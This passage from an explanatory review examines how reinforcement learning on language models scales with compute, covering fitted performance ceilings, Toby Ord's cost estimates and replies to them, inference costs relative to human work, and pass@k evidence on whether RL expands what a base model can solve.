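
The table gives the fitted constants for some of the longer runs. The standard run uses 768 rollouts per step and limits each answer to about 14,000 tokens.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 8 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 |
| 32 attempts per problem | 2,936 | 2.07 | 0.595 |
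| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling but make the run approach it more slowly. After 3,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 58% of its eventual gain, while the run with long answers has made only 8%. A developer comparing the two at that point would probably choose the standard run, even though its ceiling is lower.

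Some technical choices also had large effects on the ceiling. One program generates the rollouts and another trains the model on them, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the updates. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with either of two newer loss functions, CISPO or GSPO, also raised the ceiling considerably. DAPO's ceiling also depended on how far an update was allowed to change a token's probability.

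Other choices mainly changed the speed. They included how to average the loss over rollouts, how to scale the advantages and whether to penalise long answers. PipelineRL sends updated weights straight to the GPUs that generate rollouts, even mid-answer. This leaves fewer GPUs idle and makes training considerably more efficient.

The study is inconsistent about whether two of its design choices affect the ceiling. Its summary lists PipelineRL and the choice of training problems among the changes that mainly affect speed. But according to the detailed results, dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time raises the ceiling, and an appendix describes PipelineRL as one of the few changes that move it.

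The experiments that reversed one choice at a time suggest why the classification is difficult. All the ceilings stayed within the 0.02 margin, even when the team went back to DAPO or to lower precision. The precision fix had added nine points to the weak recipe but added almost nothing to the finished one, though it helped again on Scout. Several of these changes probably fix the same instability, so any one of them can be dropped once the others are in place. The original baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers hit the length limit. A low fitted ceiling can therefore mean that training is going wrong, rather than that the model has learned all it can.

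The conference slides for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* warn: "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" This is true by definition in the formula, since no amount of compute takes R above A. In practice, it depends on whether developers estimate A correctly and keep the recipe unchanged.

### Curves without a ceiling

Microsoft AI reports log-linear gains over many thousands of RL steps for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, meaning that scores rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training. It changed the recipe during that training, repeatedly doubling the limit on rollout length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 and switching to newer base models. To keep its progress after each switch, it fine-tuned the new base model on reasoning from the earlier RL runs and then resumed RL. About a million such examples were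 enough to match the earlier model's performance. Microsoft used the same procedure to recover when numerical errors caused a run to collapse.

The straight line therefore describes a series of recipes. Longer answers raised the ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments, and a better base model may well do the same, so Microsoft's line could consist of several S-curves, with Microsoft switching to a recipe with a higher ceiling before each curve flattened. The line is good evidence that a developer can keep getting gains from RL by changing the setup around it, but it is little evidence of how far one fixed recipe would have gone.

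The line must also end soon on some tests. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* presents the model's mathematics scores as a sign that its training produces real gains in reasoning. The model already scores 97.0% on AIME 2025, so it can gain only three more points on that test, even if its reasoning keeps improving.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept their recipe fixed and still fitted a law without a ceiling below 100%. They used RL to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their formula is

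log L = −k · log C + constant

L is the share of held-out problems the model gets wrong. The formula is a power law without a floor, so the error rate would approach zero as compute grows. It fitted the data with an R² above 0.99, and results from early training steps predicted later results well.

But the ScaleRL team's power law took this same form when its fitted ceiling came out at 1.0, and that run levelled off near 0.65. Tan and colleagues describe the constant slope as a feature of the period of rapid improvement. Their best Qwen model reached about 59% on the held-out problems, so the data don't show what happens close to 100%. The formula is useful for predicting the next stretch of training, but there is little reason to trust the limit it predicts.

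*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* directly tests the sigmoid against the straight line. Researchers at Berkeley trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both formulas, and then continued to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. A run on 48,000 mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line. In a second run, which added 5,000 coding problems, the average score and the scores on some mathematics tests levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted them better. A small change in the training problems thus coincided with a change in which formula predicted better, but with only one run of each kind and noisy scores, the experiment doesn't show that coding problems cause saturation.

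The paper also explains why both formulas fit well. In its simplified mathematical model, RL raises the probability that the AI chooses a valid strategy for solving a problem. Over a limited part of that rise in probability, the paper derives both formulas as approximations, with an error that grows with the square of the range covered. The error stays below 1% for ranges of up to 30%. An excellent fit over such a range therefore gives no reason to think that performance will reach a ceiling, as one formula predicts, rather than keep rising, as the other does.

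### More attempts at each problem

A developer with a fixed budget of rollouts can spend it on more attempts per problem or on more updates of the weights. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study this choice. They wrote the budget as

C = P · n · M

P is the number of problems per step, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of steps. A budget of one million rollouts, with 32 problems per step, is enough for about 3,900 steps at 8 attempts per problem but only 61 steps at 512 attempts.

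With few attempts, the pass rate rose quickly but soon levelled off. With more, it rose more slowly but for longer, so the best number of attempts, n, increased with the budget. A developer who used only 8 attempts could mistake the early plateau for the limit of RL. But the best n eventually stopped rising too. On fairly easy problems, which the base model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when the team tried up to 2,048.

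On hard problems, which the base model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best n levelled off sooner. This is because very large groups of attempts use much of the budget on problems the model never solves. Smaller groups allow more updates on the problems where it has some success.

On the easy set, more training attempts per problem mainly made the model more reliable, so it got all four test attempts right more often. On the hard set, they mainly increased the number of problems it could solve at least once in four test attempts. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to reduced interference, which occurs when an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. With 8 attempts, pass rates fell to near zero on some problems the model had been able to solve, while progress was more even with 128 attempts and the same total compute.

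These results seem to conflict with the ScaleRL team's finding that 8 and 32 attempts per problem made little difference. But the ScaleRL team held the total number of rollouts per step constant, so more attempts meant fewer problems. When Cheng and colleagues increased n with 32 problems per step, the batch grew too, and the ScaleRL team found that larger batches raised the ceiling. The ScaleRL team also tested a much narrower range of n and thought clearer differences might appear with larger batches.

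### What the ceiling belongs to

The main objection to the idea of an RL ceiling is that a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must flatten even if the model would keep improving on harder problems. The ScaleRL slides justify using a bounded formula on the grounds that performance is measured by accuracy. A good sigmoid fit is therefore weak evidence that RL itself has a limit.

The objection doesn't explain why the ScaleRL runs stopped at 0.61 or 0.71, far below the scale's maximum, so something else must have limited them. But a ceiling such as 0.61 applies to one recipe, one model and one set of problems. If a model can learn to solve 60% of the problems in one collection and 90% of those in another, and never solves the rest, the same training would have a ceiling of 0.6 on the first collection and 0.9 on the second. Wrong answer keys would also lower the ceiling, because the checker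 would reject correct solutions. To find such errors, Microsoft AI takes problems that its strongest model rarely gets right and has a judge compare the official answer with the model's usual answer, without telling the judge which is which.

The model matters a great deal. Scout's ceiling was ten points above that of the 8-billion-parameter model, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models learned faster, but with a diminishing advantage. They described the slope k in their law by

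k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

N is the number of parameters, and K_max and N₀ are fitted constants. A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum slope, one with 3N₀ has 75%, and one with 9N₀ has 90%. In the Qwen family, the slope increased little beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one for the same compute, because each step used less compute and it could train for more steps.

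This is a levelling-off in how fast models learn, and it doesn't imply that larger models have the same final ceiling. The evidence above 32 billion parameters also comes from a single Qwen model. The same formula fitted four Llama 3 models, but the largest reached only about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with 59% for the Qwen model of similar size. Performance after RL therefore depends on pretraining as well as parameter count.

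RL is less limited by its supply of problems than pretraining is by its supply of text, at least for a while. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant while repeating smaller and smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but using it 100 times led to overfitting. In pretraining, repeated text starts to lose value much earlier, probably because the model trains on the same text again, whereas in RL it writes new attempts each time it returns to a problem.

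Performance still plateaus earlier when the set of training problems is small. With 6,000 problems, Cheng and colleagues kept getting gains as they increased attempts per problem up to 512. With 500 problems, 256 attempts worked best, and 512 made held-out results worse. The difficulty of the problems also matters. A model trained only on very hard problems forgot how to solve easier ones. Mixing in easy problems largely prevented this, though the model did slightly worse on the hard ones.

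A ceiling on one kind of task is also weak evidence of a ceiling on another. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but barely helped with code or science questions, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles. A developer whose model's mathematics score has stopped rising may still gain a lot from RL on code.

Testing the objection about accuracy directly requires a measure with no maximum. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) used Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against one another. The study trained small neural networks, not language models, to play two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Each network played the same set of levels, and the higher score on a level counted as a win.

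Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOPs. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which corresponds to winning about 80% and 78% of comparisons against a network trained with a tenth of the compute. The same networks' average game scores were much harder to extrapolate, and in Craftax a straight line did not fit the existing data well.

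The line may not continue forever either. At 10^19 FLOPs, a hundred times the compute used for the fit, the forecast was about 80 points too high in both games. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 123 points with settings chosen from the team's scaling laws, a little over half the expected gain. This could be the beginning of a plateau, or those settings could have been poor choices so far outside the tested range. The run still set a Craftax record, with 54.0% of the maximum score compared with 20.6% for the best earlier result.

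Results on Craftax also show that RL need not follow a smooth curve. As compute increased, a smaller network overtook a larger one and then fell behind again. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this happened because the networks first learned to fight enemies, then gave that up when they discovered how to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Replacing one skill with another takes less capacity than adding a skill, and the smaller network could practise more with the same compute. They conclude that a single scaling law is unlikely to hold for every RL environment, because the order in which rewards become reachable affects what the model learns.

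## What further reinforcement learning costs: Toby Ord's estimate and the replies

A single RL run approaches its ceiling, but a company can start another with a better recipe and more compute. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much more compute further gains would take. He concluded that developers had been able to scale up RL with little added compute only because they started from almost none, and that matching the gain from one GPT generation through RL alone would take about a million times as much RL compute.

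### Two slopes on OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's pass rate on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted the pass rate against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. On both charts, the horizontal axis was logarithmic and covered a factor of about 100, and the points lay close to a straight line.

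In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compares the gains from scaling inference compute and RL compute. With 100 times as much inference compute, the pass rate rose from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added 30 points for inference and 16.5 for RL. Ord rounds the RL gain to half the inference gain, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement. Going from 20% to 80% would then take 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. Without the rounding, the RL factor is about 4,300.

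A chart from the launch of o3 covers a longer range, using another version of AIME. It shows o1's training over three tenfold increases in RL compute and o3's over one more. Across all four, the pass rate rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a gain of 60 points takes about 7,400 times as much compute, so 10,000 is a reasonable round number for this test.

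OpenAI has not published such training curves for other tests, so Ord looks for indirect evidence. If a tenfold increase in RL helps as much as about a threefold increase in inference, o3 should match o1 with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's charts roughly agree. GPT-5 likewise needs about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL it used for GPT-5, and the comparison supports Ord's rule only if the amount was about ten times o3's, as he assumes. Successive models also differ in more than RL compute. If other improvements helped o3 and GPT-5, the return on RL is lower than these comparisons suggest.

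### From 10,000 to a million

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord first converts pretraining compute into inference compute. He takes the conversion rate from two earlier estimates, a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson at Epoch AI. He reads both as implying that 100 times as much training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, so matching the gain from one generation would take three tenfold increases in inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would take six, or a million times as much RL compute.

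| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 times the inference compute raises AIME from 20% to 80% | Read off OpenAI's chart, with similar slopes for some other models and tests |
| 100 times the RL compute raises AIME from 33% to 66% | Read off OpenAI's chart |
| The RL slope holds over a factor of 10,000 | Read off OpenAI's o3 chart |
| 10 times the RL equals 3 times the inference on other tests | Token savings read off charts, GPT-5's RL compute guessed |
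| 100 times the pretraining equals 1,000 times the inference | Borrowed from earlier estimates |
| One GPT generation equals a million times the RL | Calculated from the steps above, which Ord calls an educated guess |

The borrowed exchange rate is the least certain step. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. In MIRI's example from GPQA Diamond, a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs needed 1.6 million tokens to match a 10^25-FLOP model that used 111,300, or about 14 times as many. Over a whole GPT generation, the estimated range becomes a factor of 100 to 10,000 in inference. Ord's rule turns this into a factor of 10,000 to 100 million in RL, a range of four orders of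 magnitude with his estimate of a million in the middle.

The exchange rate between RL and inference also applies only to tasks where both can improve performance. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that inference is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. But RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute. On those tasks, the earlier model's performance levels off as inference compute increases, so no exchange rate can be calculated.

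### Why the early gains were cheap

RL's poor scaling hardly mattered while RL used a tiny share of training compute. The next table shows how much a tenfold increase in RL compute adds to total training compute, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| RL compute before | Total before | Total after ten times the RL | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
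| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord suggests that the first row may describe the step from o1 to o3. In that row, a one-time 9% increase in training compute brings the same gain as tripling the number of tokens in every answer, which is an excellent return. In the third row, the same gain takes 5.5 times as much training compute. Judging by a chart that xAI showed in July 2025, its model Grok 4 had already reached that row, with as much compute used for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

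Ord estimated that by then developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size. The training would use as much electricity as the world produces in five years.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published earlier in 2025, had reached a similar conclusion about timing from different evidence. OpenAI said that o3, released about four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, by which it almost certainly meant RL compute. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 used about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs for RL, at a cost of roughly $1 million. That is 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, so R1 was already beyond the second row of the table. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron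 Ultra used about 10^23 FLOPs for RL, less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. Both were first trained on reasoning written by other models, so their low figures are weak evidence of how much RL compute it takes to advance the frontier.

The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 FLOPs. If frontier RL compute was near R1's level, it could grow about 170-fold before reaching that scale. At a tenfold increase every three to five months, this would take 7 to 11 months. Growth in RL compute would then have to slow, probably by 2026, to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

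The slowdown would be severe if nothing else changed. A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase a year, which adds about 46 points a year at the slope of the o3 chart. At fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months, and the same slope adds about 9 points a year. This calculation assumes constant returns per tenfold increase, so progress slows only because each tenfold increase takes five times as long.

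Epoch AI listed reasons why RL might fall short of even this, including a shortage of suitable problems and the cost of the experiments behind each run. It also thought that better data and algorithms might keep progress fast after compute growth slowed. Ord's forecast allows less for such improvements because he extrapolates from the slope of OpenAI's early recipes.

### How much a rollout tells the model

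In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord looked for a deeper reason for the poor slope. In pretraining, the model learns the correct next token after every prediction. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a token can convey. Much of the text is predictable, so Ord estimates that a token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

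In RL with a success-or-failure reward, the model gets one signal for a whole rollout. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in that signal is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, a rollout carries 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the maximum. In a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 1/30,000 of the 3 bits per token in pretraining. A rollout carries 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. Tasks that take a person an hour or more may require a million tokens, in which case the maximum is a millionth of a bit per token.

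Ord notes that these numbers are upper limits, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit for RL. Information also varies in usefulness, and the exact wording of a hasty online comment, for example, has little value. He guesses that RL produces narrower gains than pretraining did, making models very good at the tasks they train on but bringing fewer unexpected abilities.

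The information argument also doesn't explain the slope, as readers of Ord's essay pointed out and Ord accepted. Suppose a score follows the straight line R = R₀ + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref), where b is the gain per tenfold increase in compute. If training becomes 10,000 times less efficient, C has to be divided by 10,000, and the formula becomes

R = R₀ + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref) − 4b

The whole line drops by 4b, but every further tenfold increase in compute still adds b. A constant inefficiency makes RL need more compute from the start, but it doesn't make the returns diminish any faster. The line flattens only if the inefficiency grows during training.

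Longer rollouts could reduce how much RL scores rise with compute. In DeepSeek's published run for R1-Zero, the average answer grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. Total compute is the number of steps multiplied by the average length, so it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length. By Ord's figures, RL has a third of pretraining's slope, so longer answers could account for much of the difference. A developer can reduce this effect by limiting the length of answers or lengthening them only when the extra tokens improve results.

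*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives a different reply, explaining why RL works at all with so little information. It points out that RL often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. It argues that this happens because the few bits from RL are all about success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern details that don't affect the outcome.

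The essay's best evidence is a comparison of RL with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. Fine-tuning gives the model a signal for every token, as in pretraining, so it should easily beat RL if bits per token were what mattered. According to the essay, it does worse. The essay is openly speculative and measures neither the useful information nor the noise. It also accepts half of Ord's argument, namely that RL provides too few bits to teach a model something far from what it already knows. Bits per token are therefore a poor measure of how fast RL improves a skill the model nearly has, but they may still limit how much RL can teach.

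### Gains from training and gains from longer thinking

RL can improve a model's answers without making them longer, which adds no cost after training. It can also teach the model to make good use of much longer reasoning, which raises the cost of answering every question.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tries to separate the gain from RL at a fixed answer length from the gain from longer answers. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was the model it started from. He draws a line through the reasoning model's scores at different numbers of tokens, then measures how far below that line the older model scores at the number of tokens it uses. This gap is the gain from RL at a fixed length, and the rest of the improvement comes from using more tokens.

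| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better base model, some of the gain in the first column would be due to pretraining, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion.

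Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used the same data and found a roughly even split between gains from training and gains from inference. It estimated that the older model would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range from 1 to 100 times. About half of the effect was present when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had its extended thinking switched off. Even then, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Epoch AI counted the benefit of those extra tokens as a gain from training, while Ord counts it as a gain from inference.

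Ord's accounting is better suited to working out who pays for an improvement than to deciding what caused it. The older model could not have gained 45 points by writing 30 times as much, because it had not learned to use long reasoning. The gain in the second column therefore required both RL and inference compute, and any division of credit between them is partly a matter of convention. The data also come from only one pair of models, at the start of RL scaling. Ord says that comparing successive reasoning models would be more important.

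A developer can also pay for long reasoning once and then train a model on the results. In another essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord asks whether developers will spend their additional inference compute mainly on users' questions or inside a larger post-training process. Suppose, with invented prices, that an answer with long reasoning costs 30 cents and a short answer costs 1 cent. A developer generates ten million long answers for $3 million and trains a model to reach the same conclusions briefly. Leaving aside the cost of that training, each question now costs 29 cents less, so the developer recovers the $3 million after about 10.3 million questions, which a popular model handles quickly.

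This works only to the extent that the model can skip the intermediate steps. A mathematics problem with a short answer might in principle take very few tokens, but a model has to write out a 5,000-line program in full. Epoch AI concedes in its 2026 reply that harder tasks often need more steps, and that RL doesn't seem to fit many more steps into each token.

That reply gives two reasons why the costs should nevertheless fall quickly. Developers train smaller models on a larger model's reasoning, and they teach models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27%. GPT-5.2 reached the same score in December with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to fivefold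 a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. It warns that small models trained on a larger model's output tend to be more brittle in other work, so benchmarks may overstate their ability.

Epoch AI also doubts the RL slope, because OpenAI removed the numbers from its axes, plotted few points, and had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small expense. In the ScaleRL experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an ordinary one, which is good evidence that the slope depends on the recipe. But those two curves are hard to compare with OpenAI's. ScaleRL makes the middle 80% of its gain within about a tenfold increase in compute and then levels off at its ceiling, whereas OpenAI's pass rate kept rising over a factor of 10,000. Projecting ScaleRL's steep middle section over several more tenfold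 increases is therefore no safer than Ord's projection of OpenAI's line.

### Whether users can afford the longer thinking

If gains depend on longer reasoning, AI could become too expensive to use before it becomes much better. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replies that rising cost per task can mean two different things. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $3. If its successor does a ten-hour task for $30, spending per task has risen tenfold, but the model still costs 3% as much as the person. If the successor needs $300, it costs 30% as much, and another such step would make it more expensive than the person. Redwood Research counts only the second case as inference scaling, because there progress uses up the model's limited cost advantage over people.

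It suggested that most progress in 2025 was of the affordable kind, but its charts illustrated the idea with made-up data. A later analysis on Redwood Research's blog tested the suggestion with METR's records of AI agents working largely on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For each model, the analysis took the successful attempts at tasks close to its time horizon and divided their estimated cost by the cost of having a person do the same work. For the latest models the ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen from one frontier model to the next.

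The analysis then counted a success only if it stayed under a spending limit. With limits between a quarter and a thirty-second of what a human would cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as without a limit. If progress had come mainly from spending more on the same work, the strict limit should have slowed it considerably.

Ord had found moderate evidence, also from METR's data, that the hourly cost of AI agents was rising exponentially. The disagreement comes from how he calculated that cost. He took the spending limit per task at which a model's time horizon stops growing and divided it by the time horizon. For GPT-5 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, the limit has to be above $10, but the median cost of its successes on tasks of that length was $1.29. The limit has to be higher because the estimated horizon also depends on successes at much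 longer tasks, which cost more. According to the analysis on Redwood's blog, Ord's method overstates typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model, which also makes the trend he found unreliable.

Redwood's figures probably understate the models' costs, because they cover only successful attempts, and a model may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for it. Including failures raises the typical ratio of model cost to human cost for the early reasoning models, though there is still no upward trend across models. The costs are also estimates from token counts and list prices, and the agents' software differed between models. These problems affect the 3% figure more than the trend. Part of Ord's case still holds, because a constant share of human cost means much more inference compute per task as the tasks get longer. He was right that RL and longer reasoning go together,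 but on these tasks the longer reasoning has not yet made models cost more than the people they would replace.

### The forecast and the models of 2026

In October 2025, Ord expected a further tenfold increase in RL to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A month later, in the fuller version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a 10- or 100-fold increase. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their RL compute since, so outsiders cannot tell whether either has gone past that point.

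One premise of Ord's forecast no longer holds. He assumed that pretraining scaling had stalled, which would leave longer thinking as the only way to turn more compute into better results. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. The continued progress of 2026 refutes the broader expectation that further training would bring little improvement, but not what Ord wrote about RL, since part of that progress came from better base models.

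Older models allow a rough test of Ord's exchange rate. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the difference to RL. Since o1 scored 142.5, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 came with a gain of 6.5 points. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored 10 points above GPT-4o. By Ord's figures, a tenfold increase in RL should be worth a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, or about 3.3 points, which is roughly half the gain from o1 to o3.

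The observed gain is twice that, but some of it may come from longer reasoning, which Ord would count separately, or from other changes between the two models. GPT-4o may also have been built with better methods than GPT-4, in which case GPT-4.5's 10 points would underestimate what pretraining can add. The comparison suggests that Ord's figure of a million is too high for the combined effect of RL and the longer reasoning it makes possible, but it can't show whether the figure is right for RL with the length of reasoning held fixed.

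More recent evidence is mixed because nobody outside the companies can hold the other inputs fixed. Ivanov estimates that open models improve at about half the frontier's pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) without a lower loss. The estimate covers the period up to July 2026, so substantial gains from outside pretraining continued well after Ord's essay. But it is a single average for the whole period, so it could mask a slowdown in the last few months. Developers of open models may also have started with less RL compute and had more room to increase it at low cost, and they can train on the output of stronger models.

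nostalgebraist finds that frontier models' capability scores have risen roughly in a straight line since OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If cheap RL scaling had ended with nothing to replace it, progress should have slowed. The trend could have held because RL kept producing gains, because better training recipes made up for slower growth in compute, or because pretraining drove the gains instead. Anthropic, at least, does not appear to regard RL as exhausted. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining loss would give developers a reason to get more out of RL instead.

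Ord's claim about deployment costs has held up less well than his claim about RL's slope. He expected most future gains from RL to require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, a cost that recurs with every use. Harder tasks do use more tokens, but the cost of a given result has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year, and on METR's tasks the cost relative to human work has stayed flat. Users who want the newest ability at release may still pay the high costs he described.

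## What reinforcement learning adds to the base model, and the supply of tasks

RL can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, however much compute the developer uses. If the model never solves some kind of problem, RL has no success to reinforce, so the base model may limit what RL can achieve. The developer also needs a steady supply of tasks of the right difficulty.

### How the base model could set a ceiling

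If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a GRPO step that makes 16 attempts has a 0.16% chance of producing a success. Without a success, the model learns nothing from the problem in that step.

This limit is practical rather than absolute, since a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. Training on one problem also changes how the model handles others. If a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it will solve the long one in about 4% of attempts, even though it was never rewarded for solving a problem that long. Researchers disagree about how often RL has this effect in practice.

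To find out what a model can solve at all, they use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In an invented set of 100 problems, the base model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of 60, a 2% chance for each of 30 others, and no chance for the last 10. RL raises the 20% chance to 60% but lowers the 2% chance to 0.1%.

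| Attempts per problem | Problems solved before RL | Problems solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 36.0% |
| 8 | 54.4% | 60.2% |
| 16 | 66.6% | 60.5% |
| 256 | 89.8% | 66.8% |

RL nearly triples pass@1 but lowers pass@256 by 23 points. The fall in pass@256 shows that some solutions have become too rare to find within 256 attempts. It doesn't prove that RL has erased an ability, because with 10,000 attempts per problem, the base model and the RL-trained model would both solve about 90%.

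### The evidence that RL mostly sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It compared published RL models with their base models, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

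The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the fall in pass@256 came after step 150. After that, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, which suggests overfitting. With 128 problems per step, the model had practised each problem about 29 times by the end, so a larger set of problems might have reduced the fall. The same study compared six RL algorithms, and with three of them, pass@256 on the test problems was equal to the base model's or slightly higher. The evidence that this training failed to expand the range of problems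 the model could solve is therefore stronger than the evidence that RL necessarily shrinks that range.

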